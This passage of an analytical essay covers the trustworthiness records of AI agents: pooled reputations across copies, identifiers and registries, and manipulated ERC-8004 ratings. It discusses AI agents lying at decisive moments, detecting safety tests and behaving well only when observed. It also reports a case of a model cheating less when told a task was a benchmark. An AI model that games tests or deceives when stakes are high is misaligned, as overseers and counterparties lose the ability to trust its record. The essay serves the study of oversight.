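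If opportunists lie only at decisive moments, ten thousand truthful announcements at ordinary moments are no more informative than ten. The shared record of an agent's copies may still be useful, because some copies may already have reached decisive moments with other receivers. If these moments come at different times, receivers who have not yet reached theirs can learn from the first lie. But when a single event such as a market crash brings them all at once, receivers have no earlier example to learn from.

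Pooling also assumes that the copies behave alike. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, note that two instances of a system, such as two users' chat sessions, can behave differently because of the users' instructions, an attack or a malfunction. They suggest that a record could list incidents at several levels, including the single instance, the user, one version of the system and all its versions. A receiver could then see whether only one user's agent had lied or agents with the same model had lied for many users.

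### Records made in tests

A developer can run an agent through thousands of simulated deals in an afternoon. The value of the resulting record depends on whether the agent can tell a simulation from a real deal.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes the favourable case. A developer tests an agent one or more times and releases it only if it behaves well every time. The agent can't tell a test from real use, so it must misbehave with the same probability in both. Suppose its payoff is 0 if it fails a test, 1 if it is released and behaves well, and 5 if it is released and misbehaves. Its best strategy is then to misbehave 37.5 percent of the time with one test, about 17 percent with two, about 6 percent with three, and never with four.

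In this example, the number of tests needed is one less than the ratio of the two payoffs. If the payoff from misbehaving were 1,000 times the payoff from behaving well, 999 tests would be enough, and a developer could easily run that many. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) similarly find in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* that, if an AI can't tell whether a task is real, a developer who commits to a testing scheme can use it both to screen out misaligned AIs and to discipline them.

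All of this fails if the agent can reliably tell some real cases from tests. If one real case in ten has a feature that no test has, the agent can pass any number of tests and misbehave in those cases. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* notes that an agent may also behave well in one kind of test because it hopes to misbehave in a different situation after release. In Sobel's model, a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's tells the truth when little is at stake for the same reason.

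*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) takes seriously the objection that a capable agent could always run some randomly chosen experiment to find out whether it is in a simulation. It argues, however, that under certain conditions developers can make a simulation indistinguishable from reality. Decisive moments are probably the hardest to imitate. An invoice is easy to simulate, but a real national emergency comes with news reports and official messages that an agent with internet access can check.

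Current models often suspect that they are in a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research found this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models.

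A model may behave differently when it notices a test, and this effect may vary between versions. In a small and tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated far less often on a task when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. Mentioning the benchmark made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1. A clean test record would therefore have been a poorer guide to behaviour outside tests for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, and a receiver who relied on experience with Fable 5.1 would not have expected this.

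An agent that mistakes a real case for a test may also behave well in it. But a receiver can't count on this mistake at a decisive moment, when the agent has the most reason to check whether the case is real and the most clues to go on.

### Identifiers and registries

Receivers can allow for new names, updates and copies only if someone records them. Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system an ID with one part for the system and another for the instance. The system part would change whenever the underlying model changed, and a model retrained by a customer would get its own, with a link to the original. In the basic form of the proposal, the ID would also link to a description of the system, a database of incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

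An ID could include the system prompt, but the basic version of the proposal leaves it out. Because the prompt may contain private information, one suggestion is to show different parties different parts of an ID. Users could also avoid some of the links between instances, for example by manually copying an old conversation into a new one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs could be stolen. An agent with a stolen ID would start with somebody else's clean record.

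*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should combine its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. Including the operator would make it harder to escape a bad record by renaming an agent, and including the version would let receivers give a good record less weight after the model or software changes.

The largest working system is much looser. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It started on Ethereum in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May:

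| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings if flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median price of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

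Anyone can rate an agent, even without having dealt with it, unless they are its registered owner or operator. An owner can avoid this restriction by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove that one person controlled the accounts, since a platform might fund accounts for many users. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks more like automation than customers' opinions.

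The ratings have no fixed scale, so one reviewer can badly distort a simple average. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. The standard's designers warn against using unfiltered averages and expect outside services to calculate better scores, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services had to use the same unreliable ratings.

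An agent's registration is a token that its owner can transfer. Ratings are attached to the agent's number, so a buyer also gets its record. In Mailath and Samuelson's working paper on the trade in firms' names, competent firms tend to buy average reputations and improve them. Inept firms do better by buying either a poor reputation or a very good one, which they then use up. Agents with very good records may therefore attract the least trustworthy buyers.

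ERC-8004 has no field for what an agent announced or whether the announcement was true. A rating has a number and two labels that the reviewer can choose freely, sometimes with a file that identifies the task or payment. One reviewer could invent a label for broken promises, but another might use the same label to mean something else. In the system Chan and colleagues propose, a broken announcement would appear only if somebody reported it as an incident.

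Xiong and colleagues recommend tying every rating to a payment or task that others can verify, limiting the influence of accounts with the same funding, and making scores more expensive to change when they protect more money. These changes would make fake ratings less common. They would not expose a false commitment claim, because a receiver who believed it and yielded would rate a real deal without finding out that the claim was false.
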